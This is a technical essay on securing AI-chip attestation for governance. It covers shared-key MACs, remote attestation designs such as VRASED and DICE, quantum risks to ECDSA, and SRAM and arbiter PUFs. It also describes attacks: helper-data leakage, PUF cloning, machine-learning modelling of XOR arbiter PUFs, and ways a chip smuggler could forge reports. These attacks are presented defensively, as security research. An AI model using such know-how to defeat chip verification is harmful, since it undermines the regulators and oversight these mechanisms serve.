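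Real chips often split secret values into random parts to hide them from such measurements, and the leakage model in Kotukh's simulation doesn't cover this. The model also leaves out error correction, and including it would make the quantum computer look worse. A quantum computer would be more useful against a chip that limits how many traces an attacker can collect, for example by switching to a new working key after every few tags. The designer of such a chip should allow for an attacker who can learn as much from those traces as today's attacker could from a few dozen more.

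### Elliptic curves elsewhere in the system

An attacker with a quantum computer would do better to attack elliptic-curve cryptography in the systems around the MAC than the MAC itself. Suppose a factory in Taiwan sends a regulator the 160 MB file of device keys over a standard encrypted internet connection. The two sides use elliptic curves to agree on the encryption key. Anyone who records the traffic can store it until a quantum computer is available, then recover that key and read all five million device keys. An attacker could do the same with a stolen backup of the key store if elliptic curves protect the backup's encryption key.

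Signature schemes avoid this problem because the factory sends the verifier only public keys, and an attacker can't forge signatures until a quantum computer exists. With shared keys, an attacker can record the delivery today and decrypt it later. Many of the chips will be obsolete by then, but a master key sent this way could still be in use. The factory can protect the keys fairly simply by couriering them inside a hardware security module, encrypting them under an AES key that the two sides exchanged in person, or using ML-KEM, the post-quantum method for agreeing on keys that NIST standardised in 2024.

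Firmware updates are harder to secure. Saarinen (2024) notes in *PQC Transition in Hardware* that chipmakers such as NVIDIA need to be able to update their products, and that a malicious update could be invisible to the operating system and its users. If a chip uses ECDSA to check that an update is genuine, an attacker who recovers the manufacturer's private key with a quantum computer can install their own firmware. That firmware may be unable to read the device key, but it could write a false report and have the MAC circuit tag it. The verifier would accept the report however long the shared key was.

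Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, list firmware signing among the harder uses of cryptography to move to post-quantum methods, noting that the keys often last more than a decade and that some can never be replaced. (The lead author is Noel Grover, and all the authors have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products.) A US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to use post-quantum signatures in their most important systems by the end of 2031, but that deadline doesn't help a chip that can check only ECDSA signatures.

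Saarinen lists hash-based signatures, which don't use elliptic curves, as the replacement for current firmware signatures. Manufacturers usually put the first stage of the code that checks firmware in permanent memory, so they must choose a quantum-resistant method before the chip leaves the factory.

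## Remote attestation with a shared key

A MAC shows which chip sent a report, but not whether the report is true, since malicious firmware could make the MAC circuit tag a false one. The measurements therefore have to come from something the firmware can't alter, and nothing else should be able to use the key. Researchers worked out how to do this on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in electricity meters and medical implants, which usually have no circuits for public-key cryptography.

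### SMART's protected code

In 2012 El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, in *SMART*, proposed adding four things to a microcontroller: a routine in read-only memory (ROM), a secret key K, a circuit that controls access to both, and a circuit that erases the working memory after every reset. The manufacturer fixes the contents of the ROM when it makes the chip, so malware can't change the routine. Leaving out some optional fields, an attestation goes as follows:

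1. The verifier sends a nonce n and the first and last addresses, a and b, of the memory it wants to check.
2. The device's ordinary software starts the ROM routine, which switches off interrupts so that no other program can cut in.
3. The routine computes HMAC(K, a ‖ b ‖ n ‖ M), where M is everything stored between a and b.
4. It puts the tag where other software can read it and erases its own working data.
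5. The ordinary software sends the tag to the verifier, which knows what M should be and computes the same tag.

Malware may control steps 2 and 5, but there it can only block the response. It can't get a correct tag for memory it has altered.

The access circuit monitors the program counter, which holds the address of the instruction that the processor is running. Software can read K only while the program counter points inside the ROM, and any other attempt to read it resets the chip. Malware could still jump into the middle of the routine and use fragments of it to get at K, so the circuit also resets the chip unless the processor enters the ROM at the first instruction and leaves at the last. A reset could interrupt the routine and leave traces of K in memory, so the chip erases its memory at every reset.

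The verifier can also have the routine jump straight to the code it has just measured, with interrupts still off. A correct tag then shows that this code ran. El Defrawy and colleagues suggest using this to read an electricity meter, with a second HMAC to protect the reading. A regulator could use the same method to read a counter that records how much work an AI chip has done.

The team built SMART into open-source copies of two common microcontrollers. Doing so took fewer than 200 lines of hardware code on each and made the chips about 10% larger, mostly because of the ROM. Measuring one kilobyte took 287 milliseconds at 8 MHz.

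### What VRASED proved

SMART's designers argued informally that it was secure, but they missed a flaw. A processor takes a moment to switch off interrupts after it receives the instruction, and an interrupt in that gap could let malware get the key. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues found the flaw while developing a successor, VRASED (*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, 2018). VRASED resets the chip if any interrupt arrives while the routine is running. It also handles direct memory access, in which a separate controller copies data without involving the processor, so checking the program counter can't detect it. SMART assumed that the device could turn such controllers off.

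The team set out seven properties that the design needs. Only the routine can read the key, it leaves no trace of the key behind, and a reset clears whatever remains. The routine computes the right tag, nobody can modify it, nothing can interrupt it, and it always runs from its first instruction to its last. They then wrote ten rules for the hardware in a logic that describes how a system changes over time. The rule that protects the key is

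G { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }.

G means "at every moment". The chip resets if the processor reads (R_en) from an address (D_addr) in the key's region (KR) while the program counter (PC) is outside the routine's region (CR). A model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, confirmed all ten rules in 0.28 seconds. The HMAC code came from a library that other researchers had already verified.

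A final computer-checked proof combined these results. It shows that the tag is always

T = HMAC(KDF(K, n), M),

where M is the memory exactly as it stood when the routine started. Malware therefore can't escape by copying itself from a part of memory that the routine hasn't reached to a part it has already read. The team also proved that malware can't learn K, so anyone who could forge a report could also forge HMAC tags. All this assumes that the processor and the compiler work as specified and that nobody attacks the chip physically.

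VRASED adds 6.3% to the microcontroller's logic cells and needs 4.5 kilobytes of ROM and 2.3 kilobytes of reserved working memory. Measuring four kilobytes takes 3.6 million clock cycles, or 0.45 seconds at 8 MHz. A single elliptic-curve key exchange takes about 9 million cycles on the same type of processor, so using a shared key requires less computation on such a device. Sancus, an all-hardware design, needs only 1.3 million cycles for the same measurement but adds 12 times as many of the chip's basic logic elements as VRASED does.

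VRASED leaves out SMART's jump to the measured code. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) builds on VRASED to prove that particular code ran. *CASU* (2022) uses VRASED for software updates. The device computes an HMAC of the new software and installs it only if the result matches a token in the update request. An AI chip that did this wouldn't need elliptic curves to check its updates. But each chip has its own key, so NVIDIA would have to compute a separate token for each of five million chips. A thief who copied the key store could also install firmware as well as forge reports. Hash-based signatures avoid both problems.

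### Why requests need tags too

A SMART device measures its memory whenever anyone requests it, and it can do nothing else until it finishes. At VRASED's speed, three requests a second would keep an 8 MHz processor permanently busy. An attacker could therefore stop an industrial valve controller from working by sending repeated requests, without breaking any cryptography.

VRASED has an optional defence against false requests, which the proof also covers. The verifier sends a number c with the tag HMAC(K, c), and c must be higher in every new request. The device first compares c with the highest value it has accepted, then checks the tag, and measures its memory only if both pass. As *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) explains, it then stores c as the new highest value, so an attacker can't replay an old request. For a false request, the device has to compute only one short HMAC instead of measuring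 its whole memory. Signed requests would work less well, because checking an elliptic-curve signature would itself take millions of cycles.

An AI chip's owner is a more likely attacker than an outsider, who would have to get through the owner's network to reach the chip. Tagged requests help less against the owner. The chip would no longer return tags for nonces the owner chose, but it would still run HMAC with the secret key on every value of c the owner sent, so the owner could keep recording its power consumption. To prevent that, the chip would also have to limit how often it checks tags.

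Even genuine requests could be disruptive if they interrupted the chip's main work. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs exchange results after every step, so a half-second pause on one delays the rest. An AI chip should therefore do its measuring on a separate processor.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

SMART and VRASED measure memory on request. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from an industry standards body, measures software as the device starts up. The group published a version for shared keys in Trusted Computing Group's *Symmetric Identity Based Device Attestation* (2020). Devices start in stages, each of which loads the next, and DICE gives each stage a secret that depends on the code loaded so far:

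S₁ = KDF(U, H(L₁)), S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(L₂)), and so on.

U is a secret unique to the device, L₁ and L₂ are the code of the first and second stages, and H is a hash function. Fixed code computes the first stage's secret, S₁, and a hardware latch then hides U until the next restart. Each later stage hashes the next stage's code, passes on the new secret and erases its own secret.

In the public-key version, each stage also signs a certificate for the next. With shared keys, the last stage produces the evidence, and a verifier that has U can check it, according to Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024). For example, the last stage could send a list of all the hashes, along with a tag computed over the list and a nonce using a key derived from its secret. The verifier would recompute the secrets from U and the list, then check the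 tag.

If malware replaces the second stage, the first stage hashes the malware and passes it a secret that depends on that hash. The malware can still put the genuine hash on its list, but it doesn't have the matching secret, so its tag will be wrong. The verifier would detect the malware at the next check even if an attacker had used a quantum computer to forge the signature on an update and the chip had installed it.

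DICE doesn't detect malware that gets in after start-up. An attacker who exploits a bug in genuine firmware while it is running may be able to copy the firmware's secret. The secret is the same after every restart, so the attacker could imitate the genuine firmware until an update changed that stage or an earlier one and the verifier stopped accepting the old version. SMART can detect code that has changed since start-up, provided that the verifier asks it to check the part of memory that holds that code.

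With DICE, the factory could also keep U and give a regulator only each chip's S₁ for an approved version of the first stage. A thief who stole these secrets could forge reports for that version but not for later ones. The factory would have to deliver new secrets each time the first stage changed, 160 MB for five million chips, so that stage should change rarely.

DICE needs only a 256-bit register, a latch and some fixed code. The overview also describes MARS, a somewhat larger circuit block that collects the hashes in protected registers and authenticates them itself. MARS takes up less silicon without public-key cryptography, which matters for a cheap sensor but matters little for an AI chip like NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The case for shared keys in AI chips therefore rests almost entirely on their resistance to quantum computers.

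### Arm's HMAC option

Arm's Trusted Firmware-M, open-source security software for microcontrollers, normally signs its attestation reports with ECDSA. Developers can choose HMAC instead when they compile the software, and the rest of the report stays almost the same. Hu designed the option for devices with so little memory that leaving out the elliptic-curve code helps.

Besides the risk and cost of looking after the keys, Ban lists a loss of flexibility. A device maker that uses signatures can leave the checking to someone else, such as a cloud provider, but with HMAC the maker of the device or chip may have to run the checking service itself. HMAC also suits fewer uses.

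An AI chip would have all of these drawbacks without needing the memory savings. A regulator would have to either hold the keys itself or accept NVIDIA's word that the tags were correct. The option also covers only the attestation report. Trusted Firmware-M's boot loader normally still checks firmware with public-key signatures.

### SPDM and the danger of mixed modes

Components inside a computer can identify themselves and report their firmware through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that also underlies confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. One component, the requester, asks questions, and the other, the responder, answers. They can authenticate each other with certificates, with public keys installed in advance, or with a shared secret key. The shared-key mode works as follows:

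1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
2. The requester sends a 32-byte nonce.
3. The responder derives temporary keys from the shared key and the messages so far, and returns its own nonce with an HMAC of the conversation.
4. The requester derives the same keys, checks the HMAC and sends back one of its own, encrypted.
5. The responder checks it, and both sides derive the keys that will protect their data.

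Each side has then shown that it knows the shared key. The exchange uses nothing that Shor's algorithm could break, but anyone who records a session and later obtains the shared key can decrypt the recording. That risk matters little for firmware hashes, which are rarely secret. SPDM defines its authenticated measurement requests for the two public-key modes, so a chip in shared-key mode would have to send its hashes inside the encrypted session.

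Cremers, Dax and Naska modelled the three modes separately in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023) and proved their main security properties. When they combined everything in one model for *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), their proof software found an attack. Someone with no keys could get a responder to accept them as the holder of the shared key. The responder didn't check that a session finished in the mode it began in, so it could mistake one mode's keys for another's. The attack worked on the official reference software, and the standards body DMTF recorded it as critical, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The standard now requires the missing check, and the team proved that the corrected protocol authenticates both sides in every mode.

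The chip is usually the responder in an attestation, so this attacker would be posing as the verifier. They could send instructions to a chip that accepted commands or licences over SPDM, but the flaw wouldn't help a smuggler forge a chip's report.

The shared-key mode has also had little use. Cremers and colleagues looked for other implementations to test and found only two that supported it, the reference software and a version in Rust. Both were vulnerable. NVIDIA may not support the mode at all, since AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes a library, intended for firmware, that implements only a subset of SPDM 1.1. A chip that had only the shared-key mode would avoid the risk of confusion between modes, but NVIDIA's cloud customers rely on certificates. If a governance scheme added shared keys to the same chips, it would be safer to use a separate protocol and keys derived only for that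 purpose.

### MACs inside, a signature outside

Intel's SGX, which runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves, uses both methods. When an enclave has to prove to a distant verifier what code it contains, the processor first creates a report for another enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave:

1. The processor writes a hash of the first enclave's code into the report, along with up to 64 bytes that the enclave supplies, such as a hash of the verifier's nonce.
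2. It tags the report using AES-CMAC, with a key that only the quoting enclave can request from the processor.
3. The quoting enclave requests the key and checks the tag.
4. It signs the contents of the report with a private key, and the distant verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates from Intel.

The key for the tag comes from the processor's root seal key, which Intel says it doesn't keep. Both users of the key are on the same chip, so there is no key store for an attacker to steal from and no outsider has to verify the tag. Most of Ban's objections to shared keys therefore don't apply here. A quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signature that current versions use in the last step, but the local reports would remain secure. Intel could replace the signature with a post-quantum one without changing the first three steps.

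An AI server could work in a similar way. Its GPUs, network cards and switches would report to a local security processor using MACs, and only that processor would need to communicate with the regulator. Unlike two enclaves, these parts are separate chips, so someone would have to install matching keys in them, and again whenever a technician replaced a board.

### Measuring an AI accelerator

Measuring an AI chip's firmware is more practical than measuring all of its memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which a 1 GHz processor would take almost 20 hours to measure at VRASED's rate of about 880 cycles per byte. A hashing circuit that handled a gigabyte per second would need 80 seconds, but the result would be of little use because a model's weights change throughout training and the verifier couldn't predict them. The same circuit could measure 50 megabytes of firmware in a twentieth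 of a second, and the verifier can know in advance what the firmware should be.

VRASED's proof covers a processor with one core and 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. Extending it to a GPU would be hard because thousands of cores and many separate controllers access a GPU's memory at once. But NVIDIA's GPUs already contain a small processor that returns the signed measurements. A designer could apply VRASED's rules to that processor, give it private memory for its own code, and use DICE to derive its key at start-up. The proof would then have to cover only the small processor and its connections to the rest of the GPU.

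Physical attacks are harder to deal with. SMART and VRASED are designed for devices whose owners want them free of malware, and neither is meant to stop attackers who open the chip. A company that has smuggled 1,000 GPUs may be willing to open a few in a laboratory, even if that ruins them. The access circuit and the latch control what software can read, but they don't stop someone from examining the fuses under a microscope. The fuses hold the key even when the chip has no power.

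## Physically unclonable functions as key storage

A chip can derive its key each time it starts from tiny, random manufacturing differences between its transistors, instead of storing the key in fuses. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on these differences, so it varies even among chips of the same design. The input to a PUF is called a challenge and the output a response. Nobody chooses the responses, and the factory has no practical way to build a second chip that gives the same ones.

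*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) distinguishes weak PUFs, which have few challenge–response pairs, from strong PUFs, which have a great many. "Weak" here doesn't mean insecure. Designers mostly use weak PUFs to generate keys. With a strong PUF, the verifier can authenticate the chip without a key by checking its responses to fresh challenges, although attackers can often learn to predict those responses.

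### Power-up values of SRAM

The usual weak PUF is static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory in a processor's caches. Each SRAM cell stores a bit in two inverters, with the output of each connected to the input of the other. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight differences between its transistors usually determine which. Most cells therefore start with the same value every time, while the startup patterns of two chips differ in about half their bits.

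Some cells are so evenly balanced that electrical noise decides their value. *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives* reports tests of seven types of memory by Schrijen and van der Leest, who both worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that sells SRAM PUFs. Readings at 20°C differed from reference readings taken earlier at that temperature in about 3% to 5% of bits on average. Against the same reference, the averages were 6% to 15% at −40°C and 6.5% to 10.5% at 80°C, where the worst case was 20.5%. Changing the supply voltage by 10% had almost no effect.

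Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* that the error rate depends on how far the temperature has moved since the reference reading. They took reference readings at 25°C from two closely related microcontrollers. At 50°C the average error rate was 5.4% on one model and 7.7% on the other, so a manufacturer can't assume that a new chip will behave like its predecessor. A GPU that restarts during heavy work may be tens of degrees hotter than it was at its reference reading, unless the factory took that reading while the chip was hot.

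Ageing also adds errors. A cell that holds its usual start-up value for years gradually becomes less likely to start with that value, because the transistor that favours it wears fastest. On 16 Arduino boards that ran for two years, the average error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.0%. Overwriting the start-up pattern slows this wear, and the chip has to do it anyway to stop other software from reading the pattern. But nearly all of these measurements come from old processes with large transistors. Ageing did more damage to SRAM made in a 16-nanometre process than in a 28-nanometre one, so the H100's 4-nanometre process would need its own tests.

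### Turning a noisy response into a key

A MAC needs exactly the same key every time, since one wrong bit gives a completely different tag. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, define a pair of procedures that produce a steady key from a noisy reading:

- **Generate** takes a response w and outputs a key R and a public string P, called helper data.
- **Reproduce** takes P and a later reading w′, and outputs the same R as long as w′ differs from w in at most t places.

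The key R must look almost perfectly random even to someone who has the helper data P, provided that w was unpredictable enough. This holds however much computing power the attacker has, so a quantum computer does not help an attacker compute R from P.

Most designs use an error-correcting code, a set of strings (codewords) that differ from one another in many places, so that a codeword with a few errors is still closest to the original. At the factory, in a step called enrolment:

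1. The chip reads its response w.
2. The equipment picks random bits m and encodes them as a codeword c.
3. It stores P = w ⊕ c as helper data and hashes m to get the key.

Each time the chip starts in the field:

1. It reads w′ = w ⊕ e, where e has a 1 wherever a cell has changed.
2. It computes w′ ⊕ P = c ⊕ e, which is the codeword with the same errors.
3. It corrects the errors, recovers m and hashes it to get the key.

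If every cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, w hides c completely, so P reveals nothing about the key. The helper data can therefore be stored in ordinary flash memory on the circuit board, or the verifier can send it with the nonce.

Keeping the helper data public gives the chip's owner a chance to change it. *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) describes designs in which an attacker can learn the key by altering the helper data and watching whether the chip still works. One remedy is to hash the helper data P together with m, so that any alteration produces a different key.

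### Fifteen cells for each key bit

The simplest code repeats each bit. Suppose that the chip uses 15 cells for each key bit and takes a majority vote, and that each cell has a 10% chance of giving the wrong value. The vote fails if at least eight cells are wrong, which has probability

p = Σ C(15, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(15−i), for i from 8 to 15,

or about 3.4 in 100,000. A 256-bit key takes 3,840 cells and comes out wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^256, about 0.9%.

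That failure rate is too high. If five million chips restarted, about 43,000 would compute the wrong key, and the verifier couldn't tell their tags from forgeries. Retrying requires cutting power to the SRAM, which an ordinary reset often doesn't do. Delvaux and colleagues also warn that an average error rate hides differences between chips, so a chip with several balanced cells in one group might fail repeatedly while most chips almost never did.

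Combining two codes works much better. With five cells per bit, a majority vote gets about 0.9% of bits wrong. A standard BCH code, which can correct 18 errors in a block of 255 bits, then removes almost all of these errors. Two blocks carry 262 secret bits, enough for a 256-bit key, and need only 2,550 cells. If errors are independent, key recovery fails about three times in a trillion.

Schrijen and van der Leest designed for worse conditions, with 21% of cells wrong and the least random of the memories they tested. Their design uses 11 cells per bit and three BCH blocks to recover 345 secret bits, which it hashes to a 128-bit key. It fails less than once in a billion attempts and takes about one kilobyte of SRAM. An H100 has 50 megabytes of cache, so even several kilobytes would be negligible.

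Another approach is to pick the most stable cells at enrolment. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), the chosen cells are so reliable that a code correcting a single error is enough. But Delvaux and colleagues showed that if slightly more cells favour 1 than 0, choosing the most stable ones increases the imbalance. This makes the key easier to guess.

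### How biased cells give the key away

Bias varies considerably between memories. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) reports a bias of 49.87%, close to the ideal 50%, while *PUF for the Commons* (2023) reports that 59.6% of cells started as 1.

The same 15-fold repetition code leaks information about the key if cells start as 1 with probability 60%. If a key bit is 0, its codeword is fifteen 0s, so the helper data equals the cells' values and contains about nine 1s. If the key bit is 1, the helper data is those values flipped and contains about six 1s. An attacker can count the 1s in the public helper data and guess that the key bit is 0 whenever there are more 1s than 0s.

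This guess is right 79% of the time, which raises the attacker's chance of getting the whole 256-bit key on the first attempt from 2^−256 to about 2^−88. Cryptographers usually rate a key by this chance, so they would say it has only 88 bits of security, or about 0.35 per key bit. A 128-bit key made the same way would have 44 bits. Using more cells per bit makes the key more reliable but also gives the attacker more evidence.

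Designers can compensate for a small bias by hashing more secret bits into the key. In *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, Maes, van der Leest and colleagues analysed a published design with 52 bits to spare and found it secure only if between 41.8% and 58.2% of cells start as 1. The chip in *PUF for the Commons* falls just outside that range.

For larger biases, Maes and colleagues adapt a method of John von Neumann's. The factory takes the cells in pairs, discards the pairs 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of each remaining pair. Since 01 and 10 are equally likely whatever the bias, the kept bits are balanced. If 30% of cells start as 1, getting 1,000 usable bits takes 5,334 cells, though a refined version needs only 2,794. In both versions, the factory must not enrol a chip more than once, because noise makes a slightly different set of pairs survive each time, and comparing the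 sets would reveal information about the cells.

Chips can also resemble one another. *DUFT* (2026) estimates that the stable cells of two commercial memories contain 0.41 and 0.45 bits of unpredictability per cell, compared with 1 bit for an ideal cell. The paper attributes this to a poor sample of chips, and notes that other work found nearly ideal variation between chips of one of the two models. Still, a smuggler can buy many chips from the same production line and look for cells that tend to start with the same value, so a regulator would want measurements from a large sample before relying on the keys.

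### What a PUF adds to fuses

The main benefit is that a chip contains no key when it is powered off. Someone who opens it finds only small differences between transistors instead of a readable pattern of blown fuses, and opening it may damage the transistors.

Once the chip is running, the key is an ordinary secret in a register. As with a fused key, an owner can try to recover it by measuring the chip's power consumption while it computes tags. Since the SRAM pattern appears only at start-up, a GPU that runs for months has to hold its key for months. Li and Merchant list one PUF that avoids this by running a GPU too fast and using the resulting errors in matrix multiplication as its response. The chip could generate its key for each check and then erase it. On average, about 10% of the response bits are wrong, which error correction can handle. However, on existing GPUs the owner would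 control the software that reads the response.

SRAM PUFs can also be cloned. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, altered a second device to give the same response as the original, which to their knowledge was the first physical clone of any PUF. They attacked their own proof-of-concept device, so the result doesn't show how hard cloning the SRAM of a modern GPU would be. But they were a university team, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect that chip governance may have to withstand attackers with the resources of a state.

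Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues argue in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that few have checked whether tampering with a chip spoils its PUF, although manufacturers often assume it does. They also argue that making a PUF reliable conflicts with making it sensitive to tampering, because a PUF that survives heat, cold and age is also more likely to survive an attack.

SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) reports a proposal from Bertrand Cambou, whose company works on chip fingerprinting, to detect clones by checking for the natural noise and drift of a real device. This wouldn't work when the PUF only makes a key, because the fuzzy extractor removes the noise before the verifier receives anything. An attacker also doesn't need a physical clone to defeat a location check, because anyone who learns the PUF's response can combine it with the helper data,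 compute the key and run the MAC on an ordinary computer.

A PUF doesn't help the verifier store its copy of a shared key, which still has to go into a secure database, as *Secret Key Agreement with Physical Unclonable Functions* (2020) notes. PUF keys are random, so a verifier can't recompute them from a master key. With five million chips, the factory would again have to deliver a 160 MB list. It could instead derive each device key from a master key, encrypt it under the chip's PUF key and store the result on the board, a method that Delvaux and colleagues describe. The master key would then be as valuable to a thief as it is with fuses.

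PUFs are a better fit for keys that never leave the chip, such as the one Intel's processors use for reports between enclaves. Dodis and colleagues note that the output of a fuzzy extractor can also generate a public and private key pair for signatures. The chip would use R as the seed, send out only the public key at enrolment and recreate the private key at each startup, so nobody else would hold a secret. A quantum computer could break an ECDSA key pair made this way, but no known quantum attack would break one for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme whose keys are generated from a 32-byte seed. A PUF used this way is an alternative to fuses, and it works with either shared keys or signatures.

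## Recognising a chip by its physical responses

A verifier can use a strong PUF to authenticate a chip without a shared key, provided that factory equipment first sends the chip random challenges and records its responses. To check the chip later, the verifier sends one of the recorded challenges and compares the chip's response with the recorded one. The verifier then deletes that challenge–response pair, because anyone who observed the exchange could repeat the response.

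### Five years of daily checks

Most strong PUFs return a single bit for each challenge, which anyone could guess half the time. A chip can instead use a public formula to expand one 64-bit challenge into 256 challenges and return 256 bits. Noise will make some of these bits wrong, so the verifier has to allow for errors. Even if it accepts up to 64 wrong bits, a random guess will pass less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Because the verifier tolerates errors, the chip doesn't need the error correction required to turn its response into a key.

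Checking a chip once a day for five years takes 1,826 challenge-response pairs. At 8 bytes per challenge and 32 per response, these take up 73 kilobytes per chip, or 365 gigabytes for five million chips. A list of device keys for the same chips takes up 160 megabytes and never runs out. If a regulator became suspicious of a data centre and started checking its chips every hour, it would use up the five-year supply of pairs for those chips in 76 days.

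A thief who copies the table can pass every remaining check for every chip. The verifier can't limit the damage by storing only hashes, as websites do with passwords, because a chip's noisy response rarely matches the recorded one exactly. It can encrypt the table and keep each year's pairs in a separate place. After a theft, someone would have to visit each chip to record new pairs, since responses collected over the network might come from an impostor.

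Another option is to store a mathematical model of each PUF and compute the expected responses when needed. Ferens, Dushku and Kosta (2025) describe this in *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* as a way to share a PUF's secrets without much memory. In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, Becker examined a commercial version used in cheap radio tags, which their makers promote for payment cards and for spotting counterfeit medicines. Each tag carries an encrypted description of its own PUF, and every authorised reader has the key to decrypt it. Anyone who obtains that key can make a software copy of any tag they read.

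### Why an arbiter PUF is predictable

The best-studied strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals start together and race through a chain of, say, 64 stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals stay on their own tracks or swap. A small circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which signal arrives first. There are 2^64 possible challenges, so nobody can record all the responses.

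The result of the race depends on far fewer numbers, however. The time difference between the two signals at the end is

Δ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + w₆₅,

and the response is the sign of Δ. The weights w come from manufacturing differences. Each xᵢ is +1 if the signals swap an even number of times from stage i onwards and −1 if they swap an odd number of times, because every swap moves an earlier lead to the other track. An attacker can work out every xᵢ from the challenge, which leaves only 65 unknown weights. Each observed response gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, work through a three-stage example in which three observed responses are enough to predict a fourth with more than 70% accuracy.

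With more stages, an attacker can use logistic regression, a standard method that adjusts the weights step by step until they fit the observed responses. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, tried this on simulated 64-stage PUFs. With 640 pairs, their model predicted 95% of new responses. A real circuit is no more consistent than that when its temperature changes by 45°C. With 2,555 pairs, the model reached 99% after 0.13 seconds of training on an ordinary PC. For k stages and an error rate of ε, the attacker needs roughly

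N = (k + 1)/(2ε)

pairs. Someone eavesdropping on daily 256-bit checks would have enough for 99% accuracy after ten days, and the chip's owner, who can send it challenges at will, could collect them in moments. The attack also works on real chips. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013), in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, used more than four million pairs from physical circuits and got results very close to the simulated ones.

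### Combining several arbiter PUFs

An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs only the XOR of their responses. This makes the weights much harder to find. In the 2010 experiments, modelling four combined circuits with 99% accuracy took 12,000 pairs and less than four minutes. Five circuits took 80,000 pairs and two hours, and six took 200,000 pairs and 31 hours. Many researchers concluded that a PUF with enough circuits would be safe.

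Becker overturned this in 2015 by using the noise in the responses. The attacker sends each challenge several times and notes whether the response changes. If it does, at least one race was probably close to a tie. The attacker then searches for the weights of a single arbiter PUF that best explain the unstable responses, treating the other circuits as random noise, and repeats the search until every circuit is modelled. The number of pairs needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of circuits. In simulations, Becker modelled 16 combined circuits with 500,000 pairs and 32 circuits with 2 million. The 32-circuit model was right 84% of the time, although only 64% of the PUF's own responses were reliable.

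The commercial radio tags were much easier to copy. Each tag XORs four responses from a single arbiter PUF. Becker needed 1,024 challenge-response pairs, which took less than a fifth of a second to collect. After about 40 seconds of computation, a programmable card costing under $25 could pass as the original tag.

A designer can block this use of noise by taking majority votes inside the chip or by refusing to answer the same challenge twice. Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack*, got around both defences by following each challenge with 16 similar ones, each with the sign of a single xᵢ reversed. If many of the responses differ from the original, the race was close. In a test on a real circuit with nine arbiter PUFs, they collected responses for about 57 hours and then modelled each PUF with more than 96% accuracy.

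Small errors add up when the nine models are combined. If the errors are independent, each predicted response bit would be right only about 75% of the time, so about half of all attempts would pass a check that tolerates 64 wrong bits out of 256. A version of the attack that also fits the responses directly reached 93% accuracy on ten combined circuits in a noise-free simulation.

Sayadi and colleagues suggest hashing each challenge before it reaches the PUF, so that an attacker can't choose similar ones. Even a lightweight hash function takes about 865 logic gates, which is a lot for a radio tag but negligible for a GPU. Hashing the challenges doesn't stop Becker's attack, since the attacker can still repeat a challenge. Hashing the responses as well would block both attacks, unless the attacker can probe the wires inside the chip. But the chip would then have to correct errors before hashing.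 A chip with error correction and a hash circuit could instead derive a key from its SRAM and compute HMAC tags, so the strong PUF would add little.

### Designs that are still unbroken

Ferens and colleagues reviewed 222 papers and describe an "arms race" between PUF designers and attackers. Fei and colleagues give the example of the Interpose PUF, which researchers proposed in 2018 and others broke in 2020. A more complicated design from 2020 lasted until 2024. Good scores on statistical tests of randomness have been little help in predicting which designs would survive.

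*Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) presents a PUF that changes its own configuration. Every learning method its designers tried memorised the training data perfectly but predicted only 50% to 53% of new responses, barely better than guessing. This is encouraging, but the Interpose PUF also withstood every attack known when it appeared. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting how many challenge-response pairs an attack needs as well as how accurate it is. An attack that fails with a million pairs may work with a billion, and Becker thinks an attacker could realistically collect billions from a radio tag.

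Fei and colleagues want to replace such trials with a mathematical bound. They simulate at least a million random PUFs of the same design, group those that agree on every observed response, and measure how often the members of each group agree on new challenges. If a group's members mostly agree, an attacker can predict the response. The approach doesn't depend on any particular learning method, but it needs several simulated PUFs that match all the observations. Twenty one-bit responses can form about a million patterns, so with many more than twenty responses, most groups would contain only one PUF.

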